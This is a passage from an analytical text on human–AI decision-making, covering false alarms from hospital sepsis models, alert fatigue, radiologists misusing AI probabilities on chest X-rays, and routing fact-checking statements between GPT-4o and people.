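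| Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 29 | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory | 37 | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% |

Most of the alarms are false because few patients develop sepsis. Of 1,000 Michigan patients, about 41 develop it and 959 do not. The model's sensitivity, the share of septic patients it flags, is 60%, so it flags about 25 of the 41. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis it does not flag, is 83%, so it wrongly flags 17% of the 959, or about 163. Staff therefore get about 188 flagged patients, of whom about 25, or 13%, have sepsis.

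Write b for the base rate, s for sensitivity and c for specificity. The share of flagged patients who really have sepsis is

sb / [sb + (1 − c)(1 − b)].

On a ward where 20% of patients developed sepsis, 47% of the patients flagged by an alarm with the same sensitivity and specificity would have it. At Michigan's base rate, the specificity would have to rise from 83% to about 97.4% for even half of the flagged patients to have sepsis. When sepsis is rare, most alarms can be false even if the AUROC is high. MetroHealth had the best AUROC of the four systems but also the fewest septic patients, and four in five of its flagged patients did not have sepsis.

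An alarm can be worth keeping even if 87% of its alerts are false. At Michigan, about 16 (2%) of the 812 unflagged patients develop sepsis, so a flagged patient is more than six times as likely to have it. If a bedside check took ten minutes, checking all 188 flagged patients would take 31 hours, or 75 minutes for each case found. Most hospitals would think that time well spent. But this calculation assumes that each patient sets off only one alarm, that somebody is free to respond, and that nobody had already noticed the illness.

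The study left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour, because Epic advises against using scores from that hour if the patient has no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of all septic patients at Michigan, so the 60% that the model caught among the rest was only about 42% of the total. Presumably many of those left out were obviously ill on arrival and needed an alarm least. The definition of sepsis also required that someone had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so the study could not count patients whose sepsis nobody treated, the ones an alarm could help most. The study also did not measure whether the alarms saved lives.

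### Counting patients and counting alarms

The 13% figure counts each patient once, but version 2 produced a median of 93 scores per patient at Michigan, and each score could trigger a false alarm. About 96% of the Michigan scores that were not followed by sepsis within four hours were below the same threshold, but only 83% of patients without sepsis stayed below it for their whole hospital stay.

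Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, measured how much the model's apparent accuracy depends on the method of counting. They ran version 2 on 31,951 stays at three Tufts hospitals near Boston without showing clinicians the scores. With one result per patient, the AUROC was 0.86 and 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis. When they instead checked, for each hour of a stay, whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and only about 4% of alarms were right. That is 24 false alarms for each true one, compared with six when counting per patient.

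The usual per-patient method overstates the model's performance in several ways. For a septic patient, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset. Researchers can identify that window only afterwards, so a nurse on shift cannot use it. The method also discards any false alarms that the same patient set off earlier. For a patient without sepsis, it takes the highest score from the entire stay, but the median stay for these patients at Tufts was only 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for septic patients. Most patients without sepsis therefore went home before they could set off many alarms.

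Tufts used the general version of the model, and retraining it on local patients would probably have improved it. In the four-system study, where every site had retrained the model, the AUROC for individual scores over a 12-hour period was between 0.75 and 0.85. Even so, staff would have handled 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. Over the whole stay, the number fell to between four and eight. The model is therefore more useful for listing patients to watch than for calling someone to a bedside right away.

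### One score, different risks

In the four-system study, the threshold for catching 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. At these thresholds, a patient with a score of 25 would set off the alarm at Michigan but not at the other three sites. Michigan would have missed more than 40% of its septic patients if it had used Emory's threshold, while Emory would have caught more of its own with Michigan's but also had more false alarms. Tuttle and colleagues note that Epic recommends a threshold of 25 for a hospital's initial evaluation and that hospitals then choose their own based on local results.

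Like Stripe's fraud score, the sepsis score is not a probability, and it is not calibrated across hospitals. A doctor who moves to another hospital may therefore misjudge what counts as a high score there.

Differences between hospitals' patients probably explain much of the variation. Version 2 did better where more cases began outside the hospital and showed up in the emergency department, and worse at referral centres with sicker, more complicated patients. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes the same pattern for version 1, which did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients.

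A threshold can also go out of date within one hospital. EHRIntelligence's *EHR Sepsis Alert Volume Raises Clinician Burden Concerns* reports that alerts from Epic's model rose by 43% at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. COVID-19 causes many of the same signs as sepsis, and version 1 was trained on data from patients treated years earlier. In University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Singh recalls that nurses found the number of alerts untenable. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020.

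### What staff do with the alarms

A physician told MedCity News (2021) that Epic's warnings appeared two or three times a day. One was for a patient whose breathlessness and rapid heart rate came from a lung disease. The physician thought the warnings distressed nurses, who wondered each time whether they were failing the patient.

Even careful people learn to ignore alarms that are mostly false. This is called alert fatigue. If one alarm in 25 is true, as at Tufts, and the alarms are independent, there is an even chance that a nurse's first 17 will all be false. A nurse who has had that experience has good evidence that the alarm is usually wrong and has never seen it be right.

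Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026), in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, surveyed junior doctors at a Pennsylvania teaching hospital in 2022. Of the 80 who knew about the sepsis alert, 62 found it unhelpful and 50 complained of fatigue from excessive alerts. The most common criticism was that it appeared for patients who did not have sepsis. Almost as many said it appeared for patients they were already treating for sepsis. A third said nurses also contacted them about the same alert, and nearly half didn't know how to suppress it.

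That alert was a rule based on the SIRS checklist, in software from a rival of Epic, so the fatigue there had nothing to do with learned models. Only 92 of 673 trainees answered the survey, and annoyed trainees may have been more likely to reply. Still, their complaints are specific. An alert that could register that a patient is already being treated would address one of them without better prediction, and about a third of the doctors who found the tools unhelpful asked for this feature.

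Measured rates of staff response to sepsis alarms vary widely. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm at two Duke University hospitals that used the National Early Warning Score, a simple points system for vital signs. It produced 175,357 alerts, more than 100 in a day for some patients. Nurses ignored 86% of the alerts, and the alarm had no detectable effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care.

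How alerts are delivered also matters. In an intensive care unit, *Comparison of methods of alert acknowledgement by critical care clinicians* found that staff acknowledged 3% of sepsis alerts in the electronic record but 51% of simulated alerts sent as text pages. They typically responded to pages within two minutes. The experiment was short, though, and staff might have tired of pages too if it had continued.

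An accurate model helps patients much less if staff ignore its alarms. Suppose a model flags 60% of septic patients but staff respond to only 14% of its alarms, chosen at random. The alarm then leads to action for about 8% of septic patients. In practice, staff choose partly by which patients look ill, and those are the patients for whom they least need an alarm.

Epic's sepsis model fired more than 140,000 times at Yale in the first ten months of 2023, and staff acknowledged only 13% of the alerts, according to AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap*. The figure deserves caution because AgileMD sells a competing product, eCART, and uses the number in its marketing to show how much better eCART did. Mirugwe gives the same percentage for "one major health system" in 2023, but cites Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*. That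 paper compares six scores for general deterioration at the Yale New Haven hospitals, doesn't include Epic's sepsis model, and gives no acknowledgement rate. The 13% is plausible next to the 86% of alerts that nurses ignored at Duke, but it doesn't show how many patients went without care, because a doctor can treat a patient without clicking on the alert.

The paper that Mirugwe cited, by Edelson and colleagues, used 362,926 hospital stays to compare how well different scores predicted death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The National Early Warning Score, which a nurse can add up without a computer, had an AUROC of 0.829. This was higher than the 0.808 for the Epic Deterioration Index, a learned model that is separate from Epic's sepsis model. Another learned model, eCART, had the highest AUROC, at 0.895. At least one author was affiliated with AgileMD, but AgileMD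 had no obvious reason to favour a free points system over Epic's product.

Yet a health system in New Jersey reports good results with the same index. HIT Consultant's *How RWJBarnabas & Rutgers Scaled Epic's EDI to Cut In-Hospital Mortality* (2026) describes how the health system sent the highest-risk alerts straight to the phones of rapid response teams, whose job is to see such patients. The teams evaluated 37.5% of high-risk patients, up from 25.3%, and deaths in hospital fell by 18%. Only a controlled comparison could show how much of that fall was due to the alerts. Still, the result suggests that a mediocre score sent to people with time to act on it may do more good than a better score that interrupts staff who lack that time.

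### TREWS: asking for an answer

Researchers at Johns Hopkins took a different approach with their Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). When the model flags a patient, a clinician opens the alert and either confirms that sepsis is likely or dismisses it. The model doesn't start treatment in either case. The hospital gets a record of each judgement, which it can later compare with what happened to the patient. Paul Meehl wanted the same kind of record for experts who claimed to be more accurate than the formula.

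In a study published in 2022, Roy Adams and colleagues looked at septic patients at five hospitals whom the TREWS model had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician had confirmed the alert within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7%. The American Medical Association's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* adds that patients whose alerts were confirmed in that time got their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner.

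The study did not randomly assign patients to prompt or late confirmation, which is a serious weakness. The comparison group consisted of septic patients whose alert a clinician had dismissed, confirmed late or never answered. For some of them, a doctor had reviewed the case and wrongly ruled out sepsis. Those patients would probably have done worse with or without TREWS, because their illness was harder to recognise or their ward was busier. Adjusting for severity helps only with differences that appear in the records. The study supports the claim that septic patients do better when a clinician recognises the illness quickly, but it can't show how many would have been recognised as quickly without the alarm.

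A randomised trial avoids that problem. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues ran one in MetroHealth's emergency department, where an early-warning alert went to both the treating clinician and a pharmacist. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics sooner. Amusa and colleagues also list two stronger studies of alarms for general deterioration, with different results. In the CONCERN trial, which randomised groups of patients, mortality was 35.6% lower with the alarm. In the other trial, hospitals introduced a digital warning score in stages, and it changed neither mortality nor admissions to intensive care.

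### Silencing alarms and declining to predict

One way to deal with too many alarms is to suppress further alerts for a set period, such as eight hours, after a patient sets one off. Wong and colleagues simulated this rule for version 2 and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts. Most of the remaining alerts were still false, because the rule removes repeats but does not distinguish septic patients from the rest.

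Muting can also suppress alarms for real sepsis. When Tuttle and colleagues applied an eight-hour mute at Tufts, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think this happened because patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early on. For example, a patient might arrive at 9 a.m. with a racing heart, set off an alert, and be checked and found to have no infection. The software then stays silent until 5 p.m., even if sepsis develops at 3 p.m. and the score rises steeply. A hospital could let a much higher score override the mute, but neither study tested such a rule.

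Another remedy is to let the model abstain. COMPOSER, a machine-learning model from the University of California, San Diego, can label a case "indeterminate" and make no prediction when the patient's data differ too much from the cases it learned from. The premise is that models err more in unfamiliar cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (Singla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a way to cut unnecessary alarms.

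COMPOSER sent each nurse an average of 1.65 alerts a month, according to Amusa and colleagues, and nurses acknowledged nearly all of them promptly. After the hospitals introduced it, deaths among septic patients fell by 1.9 percentage points, or 17% in relative terms. The researchers compared 145 days with the model to 705 days without it, so the season or other changes in care could explain some of the difference. These factors less easily explain the response rate, since nurses who hear an alarm less than twice a month have little reason to form the habit of ignoring it.

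Abstaining carries a risk that the response rate doesn't measure. In routing, a case on which the model abstains goes to a person whose job is to decide it. When a sepsis score is indeterminate, no one is assigned to review it, and the patient gets ordinary care. That is safe if nurses watch such patients as closely as they did before the hospital had an alarm. But if they have come to rely on the alarm, they may take its silence as a sign that the patient is well, even though the model has made no prediction.

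## Chest X-rays: radiologists shown an AI's probabilities

If having a model advise a person on every case works anywhere, it should work for chest X-rays. The radiologist is already looking at the patient's image, so the advice is less of an interruption than a sepsis alarm is for a nurse. Software can read the image more accurately than the radiologist, who may in turn know things about the patient that the image doesn't show.

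In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) showed an AI's probabilities to 227 professional radiologists. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and 33 worked for a hospital group in Vietnam. They read X-rays of 324 past Stanford patients. The AI, CheXpert, is a neural network that Stanford researchers trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image and gives a probability for each of a list of possible findings.

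Radiologists in the experiment saw some X-rays alone, some with the AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), and some with both. For each finding, they used a slider to give the probability that it was present, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The largest group, 159 radiologists, saw each patient only once. The Vietnamese group read the same 60 patients' X-rays under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. The remaining 35 radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays first without the AI and then with it. The repeated readings let the researchers compare each radiologist's assessments of the same patient with and without the AI's probabilities.

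Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai to read every X-ray along with the clinical history. They counted a finding as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. Accuracy here means agreement with that panel. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and surrounding structures.

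### Good advice, no better diagnoses

The AI had an AUROC of 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the AI's predictions with a radiologist's own assessments reached 0.88. A typical radiologist could therefore have gained a lot from the AI, although the combination was only slightly better than the AI alone.

The radiologists did not get this gain. When they could see the AI's predictions, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by about 18%, so they did take notice of it. But their average error, the distance between their stated probability and the panel's verdict of 0 or 1, was 0.226 with the X-ray alone and rose by 0.003 with the AI, a change well within chance. They also took about 4% longer with the AI. Clinical history reduced their error by 4%, a small but statistically significant improvement, so the radiologists did have useful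 private information, as the argument for combining people with models requires.

The average combined gains and losses in accuracy. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when it put the probability of a finding below 20%, but less accurate when the probability was in the middle of the range. It also improved accuracy among radiologists who had been unsure on their own, and reduced it among those who had been confident that the finding was absent.

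Someone who reasons perfectly can't do worse on average by getting more information, because they can always ignore it. Since the AI's probabilities did harm in an identifiable group of cases, the radiologists must have been combining the evidence wrongly. Lack of effort is a less likely explanation, because offering some participants a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, and the participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the X-rays at Stanford.

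### What the AI's number should add

Bayes' rule is the correct way to combine evidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, or 1/3. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that evidence is among patients with the condition than among patients without it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.

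Agarwal and colleagues describe a radiologist's belief after seeing the AI's prediction as

log-odds with the AI = d × own log-odds + b × log [P(A | present, H) / P(A | absent, H)].

Here A is the AI's prediction and H is everything the radiologist already knows. The fraction compares how likely that prediction is when the condition is present and when it is absent, among patients who look the same to the radiologist. The weights b and d are both 1 for a radiologist who reasons correctly, starting from their own log-odds and adding only what the AI's prediction tells them beyond what they already know.

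A radiologist may mistakenly give the AI too little weight relative to their own view, so that b is smaller than d. The paper calls this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. A radiologist may also leave H out of the fraction and treat the AI as an independent source, even though the radiologist and the AI have looked at the same image. Economists call this correlation neglect, and it leads the radiologist to count shared evidence twice.

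### One shadow, counted twice

If 10% of a group of patients have pneumonia, the odds that any one of them has it are 1/9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is nine times as common in patients with pneumonia, which raises the odds to 1, a probability of 50%. But the patient has no cough or fever, which is three times as common in patients without pneumonia, so the odds fall to 1/3, a probability of 25%. The AI reports 50% because its estimate is based only on the shadow.

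The radiologist should not change the estimate. The AI reports 50% for every patient with this shadow, whether or not they have pneumonia, so the fraction in the equation is 1 and its logarithm is 0. A radiologist who treats the AI as an independent source multiplies the odds by nine again and arrives at 75%.

The AI might instead have based the same 50% on something the radiologist had missed, with the same likelihood ratio of nine. In that case 75% would be correct. The table shows where the radiologist ends up in each situation, with b = 0.26 for underweighting and d = 1 throughout:

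| How the radiologist combines the evidence | AI saw only the same shadow | AI saw something new |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 25% | 75% |
| Underweights the AI | 25% | 37% |
| Counts shared evidence twice | 75% | 75% |
| Makes both errors | 37% | 37% |

Radiologists who count shared evidence twice give the same answer in both situations, because they don't consider where the AI's number came from. This can change whether the patient gets follow-up. The median radiologist in the experiment behaved as if a false alarm were half as bad as a missed finding, which makes follow-up worthwhile above a probability of about 33%. At 25%, this patient needs no follow-up, but a radiologist who makes both errors reaches 37% and orders it. Without the AI, the same radiologist would have made the right decision.

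Underweighting alone can't do this. If d is 1 and b is between 0 and 1, the radiologist moves in the right direction but stops short of the correct answer. Any cut-off the radiologist crosses lies between the starting point and the correct answer, so whenever the radiologist changes a decision, a perfect reasoner would have changed it too. In the right-hand column, 37% is far too cautious, but it is on the correct side of 33%. An underweighted adviser may be a waste of money, but it does no harm on average. The proof needs d to be exactly 1, because people who discount their own evidence can also go wrong. Overweighting can do harm too, because it can carry someone past the correct answer.

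This argument fails when the radiologist counts evidence twice, because the shift in their estimate no longer depends on how much information the AI adds. The shift can even go in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist with no clinical history thinks there is a 50% chance that a shadow is pneumonia, and the AI, which is better at reading shadows of this kind, gives 30%. The radiologist should lower their estimate. But 30% is well above the base rate of 10%, so a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence for pneumonia raises their estimate instead, to 79% at full weight or 59% with b = 0.26.

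An unsure AI prediction can make radiologists' estimates worse. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists' average probability rose after they saw it, although combining the prediction correctly with their own judgement would have lowered it.

### Evidence for the two errors

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights using data from the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients with and without the AI. They fitted one version of the equation in which radiologists ignore the overlap and two in which they allow for it. The first version fitted much better, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88.

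The researchers then divided the readings according to what treating the AI as independent evidence would do to the radiologist's estimate. A negative number in the table means that the AI's advice reduced the error:

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Actual change in error | Change if combined correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, not too far | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
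| Moves the right way, perhaps too far | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Moves the wrong way | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The actual changes nearly cancel out. Weighted by their shares, the changes in the last column average about −0.08, roughly a third of the radiologists' error. That is probably more than training could achieve, because the correct combination comes from a model that the researchers fitted to the panel's answers.

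The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence for underweighting. The radiologists' stated probabilities were not well calibrated. When the researchers corrected them before fitting the equation, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64, so the two weights were nearly equal, but the version with double counting still fitted best. The researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance. They did rule out the explanation that fear of liability makes radiologists willing to raise a probability but not to lower it, since radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident that a finding was absent.

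Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or held mistaken beliefs about the AI. Its predictions averaged about 31% in the largest group's cases, while the panel found the two conditions in about 15%. A radiologist who took a displayed 30% at face value would have overestimated the risk even without counting any evidence twice.

Radiologists varied a good deal, and 48% of them did improve with the AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, examined what distinguished those who gained more, using all 15 findings for which the AI gave predictions. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence was closer to their actual accuracy gained more from the AI, by about half a percentage point of accuracy for each standard deviation of this calibration. The difference was not significant in the largest group alone. The result is consistent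 with a fact-checking experiment in which the underuse of AI advice was attributed to people's overconfidence in their own judgement.

### Radiologist, AI or both

If advice does harm in some cases, a hospital can withhold it in those. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the cheapest way to handle each X-ray once the AI's prediction is known. Their method resembles the routing rule for card payments but has three options: the AI alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the AI's prediction. A radiologist's reading costs $10 with or without the AI.

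For airspace opacity, whether the AI or a radiologist should decide a case depends on how much a missed finding costs. If a miss costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss is very expensive, radiologists should read about half the cases (51%), most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. Showing radiologists the prediction is rarely the best choice. It makes their decisions worse when the AI is unsure. It improves them when the AI is confident that the finding is absent, but the AI alone does better still in those cases. The researchers conclude that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI", with each handling separate cases.

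The assignment of cases would be very different if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. Seeing the AI's prediction could then only help, so there would be no reason to hide it, and the share of cases handled jointly would rise steeply once a miss cost more than $100. Even at $10,000 per miss, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because a $10 reading by the radiologist would not change the decision.

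If radiologists keep working as they do now, the version of this policy that makes the fewest serious mistakes would also save about $4.90 of reading time per case, compared with having radiologists read every case. A real hospital would probably save less. The calculation treats one finding at a time, but an X-ray usually raises several questions, and if the AI is unsure about any of them, someone has to open the image. A radiologist who receives a case without a prediction may also guess that the AI found it difficult, and read it differently. The researchers did not test the policy on radiologists, though a Swedish trial of breast screening did let an AI decide how many radiologists read each scan.

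### How much overlap is too much

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of when a person, an AI or the two together should decide, which accounts for the evidence they share. The theory assumes a large pool of independent clues about an unknown quantity, with the person and the AI each having some of them. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If the AI uses 100 clues and the person knows 67 of them, λ is 0.67.

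The person in the model knows how reliable each source is but counts the shared clues twice. Write h for the precision of the person's information, a for the precision of the AI's, and t for the precision of what everyone knew beforehand. (Precision is the inverse of variance, so more precise information has smaller errors.) The average squared errors are then

person alone: 1/(t + h)

AI alone: 1/(t + a)

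person with AI: 1/T + 2λa/T², where T = t + h + a.

The first part of the last formula, 1/T, is the error the pair would have if they shared no clues. The second part is the penalty for overlap. Comparing the formulas shows that the AI improves the person's estimate when

a > (t + h)(2λ − 1).

If less than half of the AI's information is redundant, the right-hand side is negative, and even a weak AI helps. If more than half is redundant, a weak AI makes the person worse, and only a stronger one helps. Eventually the AI becomes so strong that the person's double counting spoils its estimate, and the AI does better alone. With t and h both set to 1, the best arrangement depends on the AI's precision as follows:

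| Overlap λ | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | never | below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 0.85 | below 1 | never | above 1 |

At an overlap of 0.85, no AI is worth showing to the person. The best arrangement is to let the person decide alone until the AI is more precise, and then let the AI decide alone. If the person combined the evidence correctly, the pair would beat either one alone at every level in the table, ignoring the cost of the person's time.

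Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. That follows only if the AI can get enough information to pass the threshold, and an AI without access to the patient's history may not. Amin and colleagues also don't measure λ for any real task. Radiologists and CheXpert both have the whole image, which suggests a high overlap, but the radiologists' results can't be placed in the table without an estimate of λ.

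The theory suggests that an AI that draws on information the radiologist lacks could help more than the AI that is most accurate on its own, which a hospital would normally buy. Moehring makes this point in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, and Amin and colleagues propose training AI to predict what people miss.

Which error a hospital tries to correct first also matters. Bennouna (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, adds distrust to the model and finds that it can offset double counting. In the pneumonia example, the radiologist who made both errors ended up at 37%, much closer to the correct 25% than the one who fully trusted the AI and ended up at 75%. Training radiologists only to trust the AI more could therefore make their diagnoses worse.

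But people can underweight an AI's information and still gain a lot from it. Bennouna also analysed data on people answering test questions with a chatbot's help. They gave its information only about a quarter of the proper weight, yet their accuracy rose by 21 percentage points.

### An older AI, a panel of opinions and little practice

CheXpert dates from 2019 and gives only a probability for each finding. Research on chest X-rays has since moved to models that combine images with language and can write out their reasoning. Such a model could identify the shadow it relied on, which might make double counting easier to avoid, but the experiment did not test this. The written reasons would also have to be right. *CheXthought* (2026), a collection of reasoning recorded from 501 radiologists in 71 countries, found that the radiologists' reasoning was more factually accurate than that of leading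 models. A more accurate AI would also change how cases are assigned, probably with more going to the AI alone.

The claim that the AI beat most radiologists depends on using the panel's opinion as the standard. When the researchers used the consensus of the participants themselves instead, the AI fell from the 78th percentile to between the 43rd and the 48th. The finding that the AI's advice brought no substantial average improvement is more robust, because it held under every standard the researchers tried. None of these standards measures whether patients would have been healthier.

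The radiologists were also new to this tool. They studied 50 example images with its predictions before they started. The Vietnamese group then used it in four sessions over at least six weeks, and its effect on their accuracy did not clearly change. Years of use might make more difference. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at a US health system that introduced an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12%.

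The radiologists may have learned from experience that the AI was usually right, or they may have developed automation bias. We can't tell which from the study, because it measured how often radiologists agreed with the AI, not how often they were correct. Patients' death rates stayed about the same. Practice does seem to make radiologists give an AI's advice more weight, but this corrects only their tendency to give it too little. To stop counting the same evidence twice, they would also have to learn which parts of the advice are new to them.

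## Fact-checking: automating the confident cases and leaving people the rest

The X-ray study recommended that radiologists and AI handle separate cases, but the researchers did not test this with radiologists. Two of them have since tested the idea with people checking facts. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measured how well people judge statements when shown an AI's estimate of the probability that each is true. They used the results to calculate which statements to automate, then checked the calculation on new participants. The August 2026 version of the paper also estimates how the best design changes with a newer AI.

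### The task

The statements came from FEVEROUS, a public database of claims. Annotators wrote the claims from Wikipedia pages, and other annotators labelled them true or false. The researchers removed statements that were ungrammatical, impossible to settle or likely to go out of date. That left 41,969 statements, of which 65.4% were true.

The AI was GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2024, without internet access. The researchers asked it whether each statement was true or false and recorded the probability it gave to each word as its answer. To calibrate these scores, they sorted the statements into 200 groups by score and replaced each score with the share of statements in its group that were true.

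In July 2024, 1,501 US adults from Prolific, a website for paid online studies, each judged 30 statements. For each statement, they saw the AI's probability that it was true and a link to a Google search, then gave their own probability on a slider. A probability above 50% counted as a verdict of "true". They learned the right answer after each statement, earned 35 cents for each correct verdict, and had a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy. They took an average of 47 seconds per statement and reported using outside sources for 64% of them.

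The participants were right 73.5% of the time. The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, but it was better than the participants on some kinds of statement and worse on others.

### Comparing people with the AI at each level of confidence

Agarwal and colleagues define V(x) as the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing the AI's calibrated probability x that it is true. V(x) reflects everything that affects the person's verdict, including what they know, what they look up, how much they trust the AI and how hard they try. The researchers could therefore choose a design without first explaining people's behaviour.

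An automated system calls a statement true if x is above 50% and false if it is below, so it is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The first stage of the experiment gave these comparisons:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Automation is right | A person shown the probability is right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

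Of 100 statements that the AI gives a 50% chance of being true, automation gets 50 right and people get 62, because they can look things up. If the AI gives 100 statements a 24% chance, calling them all false gets 76 right, but people get only 73. They overturn some of the AI's mistakes, but more of its correct verdicts.

People did better than automation when x was between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. The best policy is therefore to send statements in that range to people and automate the rest. This is the routing rule from the card payments with a review cost of zero, except that the reviewer's error rate now depends on the AI's output.

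The shape of V also determines whether people should see the AI's probability for the statements they receive. Suppose the AI assigns a probability of 24% to half of a batch and 81% to the other half. People who see these figures are right 76% of the time on average, while people who see only the average, about 52%, are right about 63% of the time. Hiding the difference lowers accuracy because V is convex, meaning it curves upwards towards both ends. Between 33% and 69%, however, V is fairly flat, so people do almost as well with the average as with the exact figures.

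### Five policies on new participants

*A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024) tested five policies in September 2024 with 2,000 new participants, who judged eight statements under each policy, in random order. The researchers had registered the policies and their cut-offs in August, before they had any results from this stage.

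| AI decides | What people see for the other statements | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% or above 69% | The AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Below 40% or above 67% | The same figure, 57%, for every statement | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Nothing | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Nothing | One of three figures: 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Nothing | The same figure, 65%, for every statement | 67.3% | 68.9% |

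The best hybrid beat full automation by 1.6 percentage points, so the participants helped. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the statements between the AI and people. Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability for the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

A more elaborate way of combining AI and human judgement would hardly have helped. The researchers fitted a formula that used both the AI's probability and the one each person gave after seeing it. The formula was right 75.3% of the time, about the same as the best routing policy, which needs no human judgement on the statements it automates.

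The gain over full automation took a lot of human time. Under the best policy, people spent an average of 20 seconds per statement, counting the automated ones as zero. For 1,000 statements, that is about five and a half hours of work for 16 more correct verdicts, or 21 minutes each. An organisation that had to pay for this time would want to automate more than the experiment's rule does, unless its mistakes were costly.

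Few studies test a routing rule on new people in this way. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also found that selective automation was the most accurate, but its researchers calculated this from answers participants had already given under another design.

All five predictions were within 1.6 points of the measured accuracy. The match is a little less impressive for the two policies with automation, because nobody judged the automated statements and the researchers used the AI's expected accuracy for them in both the prediction and the result. The combined error of the five predictions was also larger than chance would usually explain (p = 0.01).

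One reason is that people were slightly less accurate in the second stage, even under the design used in both stages. Another is that V depends partly on how hard the statements are. The researchers had estimated V(65%) from statements for which the AI's confidence really was low. Under the last policy in the table, people saw "65%" beside every statement, including those that were easy for the AI, which tend to be easier for people too. This would explain why people did better than predicted under that policy.

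The prediction was more accurate for the three-figure signal. People who saw 24% were right 73% of the time, exactly as predicted. Those who saw 81% were right 78% of the time, against a prediction of 79%. A simpler method, which assumes that people do as well on each group of statements as they did without the AI's probabilities, would have predicted 61% and 74%.

### When a person has to decide every case

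If a news organisation or a court insists that a person make every decision, showing people the AI's probability does help. It raised their accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%, because they now had to judge the statements the AI was confident about, where its advice was most useful. They still did slightly worse than the AI alone.

The three-figure signal worked as well as the full probability. The researchers call it a stoplight because an organisation could replace the figures with red for "likely false", yellow for "uncertain" and green for "likely true". Participants saw only numbers, so the experiment did not test whether colours or words would work as well.

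A coarse signal can even be better than an exact one. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, studied a setting where people had no information that the AI lacked, so the main aim was to stop them from overruling good advice. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a two-level signal led to better decisions there than the full probability.

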